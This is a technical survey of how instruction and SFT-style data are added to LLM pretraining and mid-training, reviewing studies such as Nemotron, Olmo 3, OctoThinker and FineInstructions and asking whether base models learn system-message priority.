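NVIDIA routinely includes instruction data in pretraining. *Nemotron-H* (April 2025) lists "synthetic SFT-style data" as one of seven categories in its pretraining corpus, alongside web pages, mathematics, code and Wikipedia. These examples look like fine-tuning data but are mixed in with the rest of the corpus. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides them into general, STEM and code examples, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds datasets that focus on reasoning.

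The largest model in the family, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, keeps the three groups. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also used SFT-style data in the stage that extends the model's context to a million tokens. In that stage, NVIDIA alternated between very long sequences and short ones of 4,096 tokens, and used the mathematics and code examples only in the short ones, because this best preserved scores on ordinary benchmarks. The short sequences made up 8% of the stage's 33 billion tokens, or about 2.6 billion.

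NVIDIA publishes much of this material as Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a name that joins two stages once thought separate. *EngGPT2* (2026), an Italian-led project, reused the dataset and describes its contents as multiple-choice science questions with step-by-step solutions, question–answer pairs from academic texts, and exercises in code, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The description does not mention system messages.

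Other developers build on the data NVIDIA publishes, so its choices affect their models too. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains 5 billion tokens of question-answer pairs and 1.25 billion of reasoning traces from Nemotron collections. A German consortium based its Soofi S model on the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) breaks down roughly 27 trillion tokens by source and tracks seven categories of data, including SFT data, through the model's three pretraining phases.

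NVIDIA lists dialogue among the document types in the pretraining corpus of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model from August 2026, along with a small portion of question-answering and "alignment style" data. NVIDIA doesn't define "alignment style", which could mean refusals of harmful requests, polite and well-organized answers, or conversations in which the assistant follows a developer's rules. Only the last of these would bear directly on system messages.

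Some developers now add agentic traces, which record a model's actions in an environment and their results, such as edits to a program and the test results that followed. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) continues training a Nemotron 3.5 Lightning base model for 100 billion tokens, once with agentic traces in the mix and once without, then puts both versions through the same SFT. The version with traces scored 3.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.5 higher on its multilingual counterpart, which both test repairs to real software, and 6.6 higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The benefit of seeing such data early can therefore survive a full round of SFT. These are again gains in ability. Although traces contain text from more than one source, a failed test isn't an instruction that competes with the developer's.

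In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), SFT is still the stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, format its responses and apply the chat template properly, even though earlier stages already included reasoning data.

### Chat transcripts that nobody chose

Base models also train on chat data that developers never selected. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have pasted conversations with assistants into forums, blogs and bug reports, and web crawls collect those pages. Part of Olmo 3's mid-training text, for instance, comes from a crawl that Ai2 ran between September 2024 and June 2025. Public code also contains role-labeled messages, because software that calls a chat model typically builds a list of messages and labels the role of each in ordinary words, such as "system" for an instruction and "user" for a question.

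The composition tables don't show how many posted chat transcripts the data contains. Ai2's table for mid-training lists web pages, scientific PDFs and code, but not transcripts. The dialogue listed on NVIDIA's card could just as easily be film scripts as chats. Counting the transcripts would require searching an open corpus, perhaps with the tool that Liu and colleagues built to find verbatim matches in OLMo 2's data. A simple search for lines that begin with "User:" and "Assistant:" would miss every transcript in which the poster wrote "Me:" and "ChatGPT:", and it would include synthetic conversations that developers had added deliberately.

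Accidental transcripts, however many there are, are poor material for learning system-message priority. Users of chat products normally can't see the system message, so the conversations they copy begin with their own question. If the assistant then refuses to discuss a competitor's product, the transcript contains the refusal without the instruction that caused it. Code may contain the system message and a placeholder for the user's question, but it lacks the reply, which is generated only when the program runs. Complete examples, with a system message, a user who contradicts it and the model's answer, appear online mostly where people post attempts to break an assistant's rules. These posts probably favour successful attempts, which are more fun to share, so a model that learned from them would learn to follow the user over the system message.

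A model is also unlikely to learn its role tokens from web pages. When a page quotes a marker, a pipeline that handles documents as plain text splits the marker into ordinary tokens, as nanochat's tokenizer does. If a developer configures the tokenizer to recognize markers anywhere, a tutorial on chat templates becomes training data for the reserved tokens. Developers can easily control how markers are tokenized, so this would usually be a mistake.

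Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the training data of their leading models only in general terms, without itemized mixes, and don't release the base checkpoints for others to examine. This weakens one piece of evidence on the instruction hierarchy. Wallace et al. and Guo et al. strengthened the hierarchy through post-training, but the models they started with may already have seen role-structured data. Their results show that post-training can strengthen the hierarchy, but not that it can do so in a model that has never seen such data.

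### How far the claim of absence holds

The table covers material that developers added on purpose, and it includes three models from the previous section. A dash means that the documents described here don't settle the point.

| Model | Instruction–answer pairs | Turns labelled in words | Role tokens | System messages with conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Dialogues, labels unspecified | No | — |
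| Qwen3.5 base models | — | — | Yes, on unknown text | — |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Base | Yes | — | — | — |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn | No synthetic instructions | — | — | — |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | Rewritten web text only | — | No | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | — | — | — |
| Soofi S | Yes | — | — | — |
| SmolLM3 | Yes | — | Yes, in mid-training | System flag, no known conflicts |
| PLaMo 2 | Tagged tasks | — | Yes, in pretraining | — |
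| Laguna M.1 | — | — | Yes, in mid-training | — |

Base models have now generally seen role structure in the form of instruction–answer pairs. Developers have to make a special release to offer a model without them, and Arcee's release may still contain question–answer pairs.

The column for worded labels is the least documented, though these labels are the least likely to be missing from the training data. The web has so many plays, interviews and chat logs that a developer would have to filter heavily to keep out every labelled speaker. It is unclear how often the labels marked a user and an assistant.

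Some released base models saw role tokens during training and others did not, so a general claim about "base models" would be wrong either way. If a model's documentation doesn't cover this but its weights are public, the embeddings offer a partial check. In a model whose input embeddings are separate from its output embeddings, the input embedding of an unused role token should still be close to random. This check can show that the developer trained the token, but not whether the surrounding text was a conversation.

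The claim remains plausible only for system messages with conflict examples. None of these developers has confirmed putting such examples into pretraining or mid-training, and the data they describe in most detail consists of tasks with one source of instructions. Some conflict examples could still be included under a broad label such as "SFT-style" or "alignment style". Anyone can search NVIDIA's public datasets and the original Tülu 3 conversations for them.

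## Adding instruction data in the last part of pretraining

Developers who put instruction data into a base model usually add it late, in mid-training, partly because they have little of it. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) had 3.5 billion tokens of instruction data for training runs of 128 billion tokens. Spread over a whole run, it would have made up less than 3% of the text. Adding the same data in a shorter final stage gives it a larger share of that stage without repeating it.

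The other reason is that a mix of web text and instruction data falls between the web text used earlier in pretraining and the data used in SFT. SFT data consists almost entirely of requests followed by answers, which are rare on web pages. A model already trained on the mix should start SFT with a lower loss, so SFT has less to change and is less likely to damage what the model has learned. Liu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, describe such data as a bridge between the two distributions.

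### Why a closer start should reduce forgetting

SFT on a narrow dataset tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on it. Let W be the loss on web text and T the loss on the SFT data. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters when SFT begins and θₖ for its parameters after k steps, then

W(θₖ) − W(θ₀) ≤ −η Σ ∇W · ∇T + c η (T(θ₀) − Tₘᵢₙ)

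The left side is the amount of forgetting. On the right, η is the learning rate, Tₘᵢₙ is the lowest possible loss on the SFT data, and c reflects how sharply the gradient of W can change. The sum compares the directions of the two losses' gradients at each step of SFT. Where the directions agree, a step that improves the model on SFT data also improves it on web text, which lowers the limit on forgetting. The last term is the improvement that SFT still has to make. Mid-training on similar data shrinks this term by reducing T(θ₀).

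Lowering the upper limit on forgetting doesn't guarantee less forgetting, because the actual amount could be well below the limit in both cases. The derivation also assumes that the losses are smooth near the parameters SFT passes through, which the researchers don't claim is true of large language models in general.

Testing the account requires a measure of how close two datasets are. Liu and colleagues first tried embedding models, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, but these gave implausible results for code. They settled on counting how often each token occurs in each dataset and combining three scores:

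similarity = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon

The cosine score compares the two lists of token frequencies. The Jaccard score is the number of distinct tokens that both datasets use, divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in at least one of them. The Jensen–Shannon score treats the frequencies as probability distributions and measures how much they overlap. A dataset has a similarity of 1 with itself. The researchers score each mid-training mix with its web text included, so that a mix with a little code and a lot of web text scores as only slightly closer to code than web text alone.

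Web text has a similarity of 0.54 to their Python dataset, and adding code raises this to 0.70. They call the reduction in distance the mix's proximity advantage. It correlated with how much mid-training lowered the loss after SFT, at 0.87 in their smallest model and more weakly in larger ones. However, each model size has only 20 combinations of mid-training mix and SFT dataset, and many have a proximity advantage near zero, so a few combinations involving code and mathematics probably account for most of the correlation.

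### Results after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues trained small models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from scratch on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added a 1-billion-parameter model in a revised version of the paper. At a set point in training, they began replacing some of the web text with one of five kinds of data, while a control model continued on C4 alone. They then fine-tuned every model on four datasets and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the 160-million-parameter model's loss on held-out SFT data, where lower is better.

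| Added in mid-training | Python code | GSM8K | LIMA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (C4 only) | 2.314 | 1.163 | 3.828 | 2.705 |
| Code, 20% | 2.134 | 1.134 | 3.810 | 2.728 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 2.332 | 1.114 | 3.795 | 2.740 |
| Flan instructions, 5% | 2.318 | 1.152 | 3.836 | 2.708 |
| General knowledge and dialogue, 20% | 2.306 | 1.145 | 3.736 | 2.673 |
| Higher-quality web text, 20% | 2.305 | 1.149 | 3.792 | 2.671 |

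Mid-training on code before SFT on code gave the largest benefit. It reduced the loss by 0.18, which means that the model gives each correct next token about 20% more probability on average. Mid-training on mathematics before SFT on GSM8K increased this probability by 5%. Code mid-training also reduced forgetting, as the account predicts. After SFT on Python, the loss on web text was 5.079 with code mid-training and 5.254 without it.

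Adding Flan had almost no effect. The LIMA column is the most surprising, because the model trained with Flan ended with a slightly higher loss than the control at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, even though LIMA consists of 1,000 instruction examples and instruction data should help most there. This is probably because the two datasets have little in common besides being called instruction data. Most answers in Flan are short, while LIMA contains open-ended questions with long answers. The mix that includes dialogue lowered the loss on LIMA at the two smaller sizes, but not at 410 million parameters.

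The comparison is also unfair to Flan, which started late and had the smallest share. Liu and colleagues chose each starting point so that no dataset would repeat, so code was added after about a tenth of training and Flan after about two thirds. I calculate from the steps and shares that the models were trained on roughly 23 billion tokens of code but only 2.2 billion of Flan.

Dataset size, starting point and kind of data all differ at once, so the result is weak evidence that instruction data itself is ineffective.

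### Starting time and mixture weight

The researchers' own tests with code show that starting late can remove nearly all of the benefit. In the first version of the paper, the 160-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.205 on Python when code made up 20% of the text from 12 billion tokens onward. When code started at 105 billion tokens, the loss was 2.374, compared with 2.382 for no code.

Using a larger share of code didn't make up for adding it later. Liu and colleagues compared 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, 20% starting at 63 billion and 30% starting at 84 billion. The two later runs included about 13 billion tokens of code, compared with 8.6 billion in the first, but the results got worse with each delay. Starting early with 80% code gave the lowest loss on Python of any combination, but when code was added at 105 billion tokens, 80% did much worse than 10%. They first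 concluded that timing matters more than mixture weight, but the revised version of the paper puts more emphasis on how the two interact.

They suggest that a model late in pretraining may no longer be plastic enough to absorb a large amount of specialized data. A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which follows a cosine curve in these runs and is down to about a tenth of its peak at 105 billion tokens, so the same data changes the parameters much less. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. If the learning rate is responsible, a developer could start adding the data late and raise the learning rate again.

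The 160-million-parameter model that switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens ended with a loss of 2.219 on Python, worse than the 20% mix, and showed more forgetting than the control model. The later start could again explain part of the difference, but the result still supports the usual practice of mixing instruction data with plenty of web text.

Liu and colleagues ran the timing and weight tests only with code and only on their two smallest models, so the tests don't show when to add conversations to a model a thousand times larger. The tests do make the weak Flan result harder to interpret, because Flan was introduced at a point in training where code may also have lost much of its effect.

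### Olmo 3 with and without post-training data

A much larger training run provides more favourable evidence. Ettinger and colleagues took one of the intermediate mid-training mixes for Olmo 3 and ran it twice for 100 billion tokens, once in full and once without its instruction data and thinking traces. The table shows the base models' scores on Ai2's own benchmark suite. The last column gives a rough guide to chance variation by showing the difference between two mid-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model on the same data with different random seeds.

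| Benchmark group | Without | With | Gain | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 63.6 | 64.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 74.0 | 75.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Questions with written answers | 66.7 | 68.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Filling gaps in code | 29.2 | 31.9 | 2.7 | — |
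| Average | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 | — |

Every group improved, and mathematics improved by far more than the seeds differed. The gain in code is small enough to be chance.

Ai2 removed the instruction data and the thinking traces together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. In a smaller experiment of 5 billion tokens, two of the new reasoning datasets raised the score on GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and on Minerva, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 6.3 to 13.6. They also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 55.2 to 53.7. This suggests that the thinking traces produced most of the gain in mathematics and that the instruction data helped with general questions. Ettinger and colleagues also found in other short runs that Flan improves question answering. But short runs don't reliably predict how the full mix will perform. The same reasoning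 data raised one code benchmark by more than 11 points in the short run, while the code group as a whole gained barely one point in the 100-billion-token comparison.

Ai2 reports only base-model scores for the matched pair, so it is unclear how much of the 1.9-point gain from instruction data and thinking traces would remain after SFT. Across successive versions of the mix, base-model gains carried over unevenly. Between the first and third versions, the base average rose by 1.0 point, but the average after SFT rose by only 0.1. Between the third and fifth, the base average rose by 2.4 points and the average after SFT rose by 2.0.

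### Leaked questions and familiar formats

Instruction datasets often look like tests because people made them from tests, and Flan is the clearest case. When Ai2 searched its mid-training data for benchmark questions, many matches were in Flan and NVIDIA's Nemotron data. Some were complete validation or test sets, with the original fields copied exactly into a template. For DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Ai2 removed more than 60,000 training examples from Flan and other sources.

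The matched comparison used a mix from before this clean-up, so the version with instruction data was exposed to leaked questions in Flan that the other version wasn't. The gain on questions with written answers is the most doubtful, since that group includes DROP and SQuAD, another reading-comprehension benchmark.

To measure the effect of leaks, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the final 100-billion-token run with the uncleaned data. Cleaning lowered the scores on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, some of them substantially. It made no difference on a set of LeetCode programming problems, where the model scored close to zero either way, or on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD that it had already mastered. The GSM8K score improved, as mentioned in the comparison of formats. The other scores may have fallen because the model had memorized fewer answers, or because it had less legitimate practice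 on similar problems, since Ai2 removed the benchmarks' training examples as well as their test questions.

Even after leaked questions are removed, instruction data can raise scores by making a model familiar with the test format. A model may learn from Flan that a question with four options should be answered with a single letter, and then score higher on every multiple-choice test without knowing anything new. SFT teaches such conventions anyway, so this gain should shrink once the models trained with and without instruction data have both undergone SFT. The small models from Carnegie Mellon kept their gains in code and mathematics after SFT, which suggests that those gains didn't come only from learning the format.

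### One percent of instruction data before reinforcement learning

Instruction data may also affect how well a model responds to RL. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing two base models with 3 billion parameters each under the same RL on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 wrote steadily longer correct solutions and its scores rose, while Llama 3.2 typically gave a final answer at once and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

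In one study, researchers gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data mixes, then applied RL to each resulting model. High-quality mathematical web pages helped. Replacing 10% of them with questions and short worked solutions brought no further improvement after RL. Long solutions, in which the model reflects and corrects itself, brought large gains but made training unstable, with sudden drops in scores and sharp increases in response length.

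They then added conversations and instruction-following examples as 1% of the mix, or about 200 million tokens, with 89% web text and 10% worked solutions. When the solutions were short, the model that had seen instruction data did better than the one without it after about 200 steps of RL, and its responses lengthened more smoothly. When the solutions were long, it did better after about 150 steps, but its scores still declined later and its responses still grew rapidly.

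The delay is evidence against the idea that the instruction data helped only by teaching the format. If it had, the model trained on that data should have led at the start and lost its lead as the other model learned the format. If each step used one batch of 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, each model had generated about 400,000 solutions by step 200. The RL prompts also used the labels "Question" and "Answer", whereas the instruction data used "User" and "Assistant". Something more general than the labels seems to have helped, perhaps a tendency to respond to the request in a prompt. However, the evidence is two training curves for one small model, and Wang and colleagues leave separating the effects of question-and-answer format and content to future work.

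They say in their summary that a small amount of instruction data reduces the collapse that long solutions cause, but in their results most of the stability came from two other changes. The first was a new RL prompt, which opens by describing a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. With this prompt, response length grew more gradually, although scores still fell late in training. The second was raising the maximum length in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, which kept training stable for 400 steps.

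The new prompt uses the same labels as the instruction data, so earlier exposure to that data might have made the prompt more effective. Checking this would require trying the prompt on a model that hadn't seen the conversations. Wang and colleagues later raised instruction data to 10% in the final stage of their full recipe, but they did this in all three versions of the model, so there is no version without the increase to compare against.

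### What happens to earlier abilities

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) adopted the idea of adding a little instruction data in their study of seven base models from four families. They used much the same chat datasets, about 0.9 billion tokens in total, and labelled each turn "User:" or "Assistant:". They didn't test a mix without the conversations, so we can't tell whether the instruction data contributed to the large gains they report in mathematics and code.

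The base version of Granite 3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, scored 46.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a reply meets requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. After mid-training on 27 billion tokens that included conversations and instruction-following examples, it scored between 45.6 and 46.5, depending on the data mix, so the training did not make it better at following instructions. The conversations may have offset a loss that the mathematics and code would otherwise have caused, but there is no way to know without a control.

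However, the same model's score on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, fell by about 5 points, even though the mix included general web text to prevent this. Performance on long inputs fell much more. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the score at 128,000 tokens dropped from 59.1 to 6.5 after mid-training on mathematics and code, while the score at 8,000 tokens rose slightly. Runwal and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. A thousand further steps on long texts raised the score to 38.4, or to 42.2 when 15% of the base model's weights were averaged in first.

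This kind of loss could make a model follow the system message less reliably, even if the way it ranks messages hasn't changed. The system message comes first, so in a very long conversation it is far from the reply. A model that has trouble using text from 100,000 tokens earlier may ignore the system message because it can't retrieve it. Developers who mid-train on short conversations would need to test for this separately.

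### Why these results don't extend to system messages

None of these experiments tested whether a model follows the system message when the user contradicts it. Liu and colleagues measured loss on held-out text. Ettinger and colleagues measured benchmark scores, and Wang and colleagues measured both benchmark scores and response length. Runwal and colleagues came closest by using IFEval, but its requirements are part of the user's request, and no other message contradicts them.

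The models had little opportunity to learn this from the training data. In both studies that used worded labels, the format had places for the user and the assistant but not for a system message. Olmo 3's blank lines removed whatever distinction the original conversations contained.

The bridging account holds that mid-training works by bringing the model closer to its SFT data. Even if that data teaches system-message priority, the account doesn't show that earlier instruction data helps teach it, because its measure of closeness counts tokens and ignores their order. In the conversation about Peru, the system message asks for French, the user asks for English and the assistant answers in French. A second conversation could reverse the languages, with the assistant answering in English. Swapping the two replies would make the assistant obey the user in both conversations, but the pair would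 contain exactly the same tokens. By this measure, a dataset that teaches a model to obey the system message can be identical to one that teaches it to obey the user.

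## Pretraining on instructions and answers from the start

In those experiments, the training mix was mostly ordinary text, with a small share of instruction data. A few research groups have gone further and turned web pages into requests and answers. In the most thorough version, the model trains on no ordinary documents.

### Adding questions to web pages

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) started this line of work in *Instruction Pre-Training*. They took datasets in which the answer depends on a given passage and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write the questions and answers from the passage. The model produced about five pairs per web page. They applied it to a fifth of a corpus of 200 million pages (100 billion tokens), which gave them 200 million pairs totalling about 10 billion tokens. They kept each converted page in the training text with its pairs attached and computed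 the loss on every token.

They used no chat template. When a user asked about ChatML in the Hugging Face thread *Thanks for the models and data, I have some questions*, they replied that they were training a base model rather than a chat model, so they varied the format with templates from the Flan collection.

The gains were modest. With the same number of training tokens, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 46.6 for a model with 500 million parameters and from 48.6 to 49.7 for one with 1.3 billion. At the smaller size, a second control trained on plain web text plus the datasets used to build the question-writing model. Without BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark on which this control scored unusually low, the averages are 43.6 for plain text, 44.1 for the control and 44.7 for the full method, so nearly half of the remaining gain came from adding existing datasets.

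After pretraining, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of the smaller model on instructions. The version pretrained with pairs soon scored higher on MMLU and kept improving. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the two stages, as in the bridging account. But the fine-tuning data came from the same Flan collection as the pretraining templates, so this version also began fine-tuning with some familiarity with the format.

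Their experiments on specialized text are more revealing. They continued training Llama 3 8B on biomedical or financial documents, this time converting every document, and mixed in general instructions. The table gives average scores on tests from each field.

| Further training | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| General instructions and plain documents | 58.4 | 72.0 |
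| General instructions and documents converted singly | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| General instructions and documents converted in series | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Adding plain documents to the general instructions did not improve results, and neither did adding documents converted one at a time. Only the last version helped. The question writer saw earlier documents with their pairs and wrote similar tasks for the next document, so each training example contained several tasks of the same kind in a row. This is good practice for prompts that begin with worked examples. Cheng and colleagues also attribute the weaker result for single documents to poorer performance with prompts, so part of the benefit is probably skill at using a prompt rather than knowledge of medicine or finance.

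### How FineInstructions converts a document

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, removed the original documents and trained only on the instruction-answer pairs. To make the instructions resemble what people really ask, they started with about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines, chat logs, prompt libraries and existing instruction datasets, and filtered out harmful queries and any that overlapped with common benchmarks.

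A small model then replaced the specific parts of each query with descriptions of what could go there. One template is a question about the effects of "a medical or psychological condition". The model also briefly described the kind of document that could answer such a question. This produced about 18 million templates.

The next step matches documents to templates. An embedding model compares documents with template descriptions, and a pair counts as a possible match if their similarity exceeds 0.865. A single embedding of a long document would blur its topics together, so Patel and colleagues compute five more, each centred on a different part. For a document of T tokens, the token at position t gets a weight in the k-th embedding proportional to

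exp(−½ ((t − kT/6) / 0.05T)²), for k = 1, …, 5

The centres are therefore at one sixth, two sixths and so on through the document, and the weight falls off quickly on either side of each centre. Sampling among the matches favours a mix of simple and complex templates similar to the mix in real chat logs.

Another small model fills in each template and finds the answer in the document. It may rephrase slightly or add a few opening words, but at least 80% of the answer must be copied from the source. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and a program copies the text in between.

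For instance, the pipeline turned a mailing-list argument about diabetes and flossing into the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and an answer about gum disease and dry mouth. The answer kept the misspelling "xerosomia" from the original email, so copying from a source preserves its mistakes as well as its facts.

Finally, a judge model rates each pair from 1 to 5 for how well the answer addresses the request, and only pairs rated 4 or 5 remain. Each document ends up with about three pairs, and their combined length can't exceed the document's. Any unused token allowance carries over to later documents. The training text uses the plain-text labels "Instruction:" for the request and "Answer:" for the reply instead of role tokens.

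### Scores at equal token counts

Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on two corpora. The first was a sample of about 23 billion tokens that Cheng and colleagues had released in both plain and converted form. The second had about 300 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's web dataset. Training made four passes over the first corpus and one over the second.

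NVIDIA's dataset also supplied three synthetic alternatives: rephrased pages (a method called WRAP), generated questions and answers, and a mixture that adds summaries and lists of key facts. All versions of a corpus had the same number of tokens.

MixEval draws questions from academic benchmarks and grades written answers against a reference. MT-Bench-101 rates replies to open-ended requests out of 10. On AlpacaEval, a judge model chooses between two replies, and the last column shows how often the judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the model in that row.

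| Training text | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Plain documents | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | — |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Plain documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased pages | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
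| Questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| NVIDIA's mixture | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | — |

FineInstructions scored highest in every column, and its lead over the other question-and-answer datasets suggests that the kind of question matters. Patel and colleagues credit the realistic requests, the copied answers and the judge, but they tested only the judge separately. At 300 billion tokens, using the judge made almost no difference on MixEval but raised the win rate against plain documents from 54.9% to 63.6%.

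The advantage on MixEval also held at other sizes. The 300-million-parameter model scored 31.9, compared with 18.5 for the one trained on plain documents, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.6, compared with 33.0. Patel and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all three benchmarks, but on MT-Bench-101 the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.3, slightly below the 4.4 of the one trained on plain documents.

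Equal token counts make this a fairer test than most, but the models trained on synthetic text still benefited from the extra compute that language models used to generate it. They also had an advantage in format, because the tests were run straight after pretraining with prompts labelled "Instruction:" and "Answer:", which would have been rare in the plain documents used to train the other models. Without SFT afterwards, it's hard to tell how much of the lead would remain in a finished assistant.

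### Whether the model loses knowledge

Replacing documents with answers discards some of their text. The model never trains on a passage that no template covers, and most excerpts in FineInstructions come from between 19% and 71% of the way through a document. The subject matter is also uneven. About half of the instructions come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions. Science accounts for 37% of instructions, but mathematics for only 0.58% and code for 0.25%. A model trained on this data would probably have less knowledge than one trained on the full documents.

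The MixEval results by source give a partial answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Plain, 23B | FineInstructions, 23B | Plain, 300B | FineInstructions, 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,328 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| MMLU | 681 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| DROP | 473 | 5.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 38.0 |

TriviaQA is the best test of factual recall here, because the model has to produce a fact without options or a passage to consult. On the smaller corpus, FineInstructions improved the score by 10 points. On the larger one, the two methods were tied. So the objection fails for common facts, but so does the claim in the paper's conclusion that the method improves knowledge absorption, at least at 300 billion tokens. (ByteDance's Seed-OSS pair showed a small loss of factual recall, on a different test.)

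MMLU and DROP account for almost two thirds of the overall gain on the larger corpus. DROP supplies the passage, so it mainly tests reading. MMLU tests knowledge, but in this experiment its scores barely depended on how much text the model was trained on. Neither method did better on MMLU with 300 billion tokens than with four passes over 23 billion, while both improved greatly on TriviaQA. The model trained on plain documents scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, probably because choosing among lettered options didn't reveal all it had learned.

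None of these tests was designed to measure knowledge of rare facts. Patel and colleagues also concede that standard pretraining likely does better on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, which they didn't report. Their models tend to write long answers and give short ones a low probability, so benchmarks that compare the probabilities of fixed answers would understate their ability. That is a good reason to avoid such benchmarks, but it also shows that training only on answers narrows the range of text to which the model gives high probability.

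### How much instruction data, and what kind

Training on 100% instruction data may be unnecessary. Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, varied the share of instruction data in continued pretraining. They started from four base models with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters and used 130 million English and Japanese examples, some of them multi-turn conversations. The examples totaled 90 to 95 billion tokens, and the loss covered both requests and answers.

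Scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests graded by another model, improved most between 0% and 20% instruction data and levelled off between 80% and 100%. The same pattern appeared after every model had gone through identical SFT on about a million examples, each time with three random seeds. This evidence, which *FineInstructions* lacks, suggests that the benefit goes beyond familiarity with the question-and-answer format, since the SFT data would have taught that to all the models. However, the base models had already been trained on between 2 and 18 trillion tokens, so the experiment can't show how much plain text a model needs when trained from scratch.

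Kodama and Oda also varied the kind of task. Averaged over the four models, the English score was 4.97 out of 10 with equal parts code, mathematics, reasoning and general requests. It was 4.85 with reasoning alone and 4.29 with general requests alone, the lowest of any single category. General requests are the closest of the four to everyday chat, so making pretraining data more conversational doesn't by itself make a model better at conversation. Later SFT still improved mathematics and reasoning, but coding ability depended mostly on what the model had learned before SFT.

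More Japanese data steadily improved the Japanese scores. For three of the models, making 20% to 60% of the data Japanese also improved the English scores, but these fell as the share approached 100%. Kodama and Oda conclude that reasoning in English requires English instruction data, because English reasoning scores fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points with Japanese data alone. But those scores also fell by 0.1 to 1.0 points with English data alone. MT-Bench has only ten reasoning questions, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of either language's data.

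### Mixing conversations with specialized text

None of this data uses a full chat format. In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) moved real chat data from fine-tuning into continued pretraining. They trained on two general collections of conversations mixed with Wikipedia, mathematical or programming text. They reasoned that a model learns to use knowledge by answering questions, so it should practise this while it acquires the knowledge.

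However, Jiang and colleagues removed the chat template before pretraining, to separate knowledge from format. In their illustration, a conversation opens with a system message telling the model that it is a maths tutor. The pretraining version omits this message and the role markers, and starts with the user's request, followed directly by the answer. The markers for system, user and assistant return only in a later, smaller round of fine-tuning, which reuses some of the same examples.

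They also added a safeguard against forgetting. At each position, they take the scores that the original model gives to every possible next token and, if its first choice is wrong, swap that token's score with the correct token's. Suppose the original model expects "Paris" but the text has "Lyon". After the swap, "Lyon" has the highest score and all the other cities keep the scores they had. The new model trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

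loss = α · L(next token) + (1 − α) · L(swapped scores)

The second term penalizes departures from the swapped distribution, so the model can learn the correct word without changing the rest of its predictions much.

Adding conversations prevented most of the damage that specialized text can do. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B on code alone, its code score fell from 60.0 to 41.9. Adding conversations brought it back to 58.5, and adding the safeguard as well brought it to 60.2. That is almost the same as before training, so the code led to little improvement that the tests could detect. For Llama 3 8B, training on conversations together with mathematical text, Wikipedia or code raised the mathematics score from 33.6 to between 38.0 and 39.4. The mathematical text did no better than the other two, so the gain must have come from the conversations.

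After fine-tuning, the method beat the usual order of training in five of six comparisons and scored 0.9 points higher on average across all six. Jiang and colleagues didn't try leaving the template in place, so their experiment tests when to use conversations but can't show whether early role markers help.
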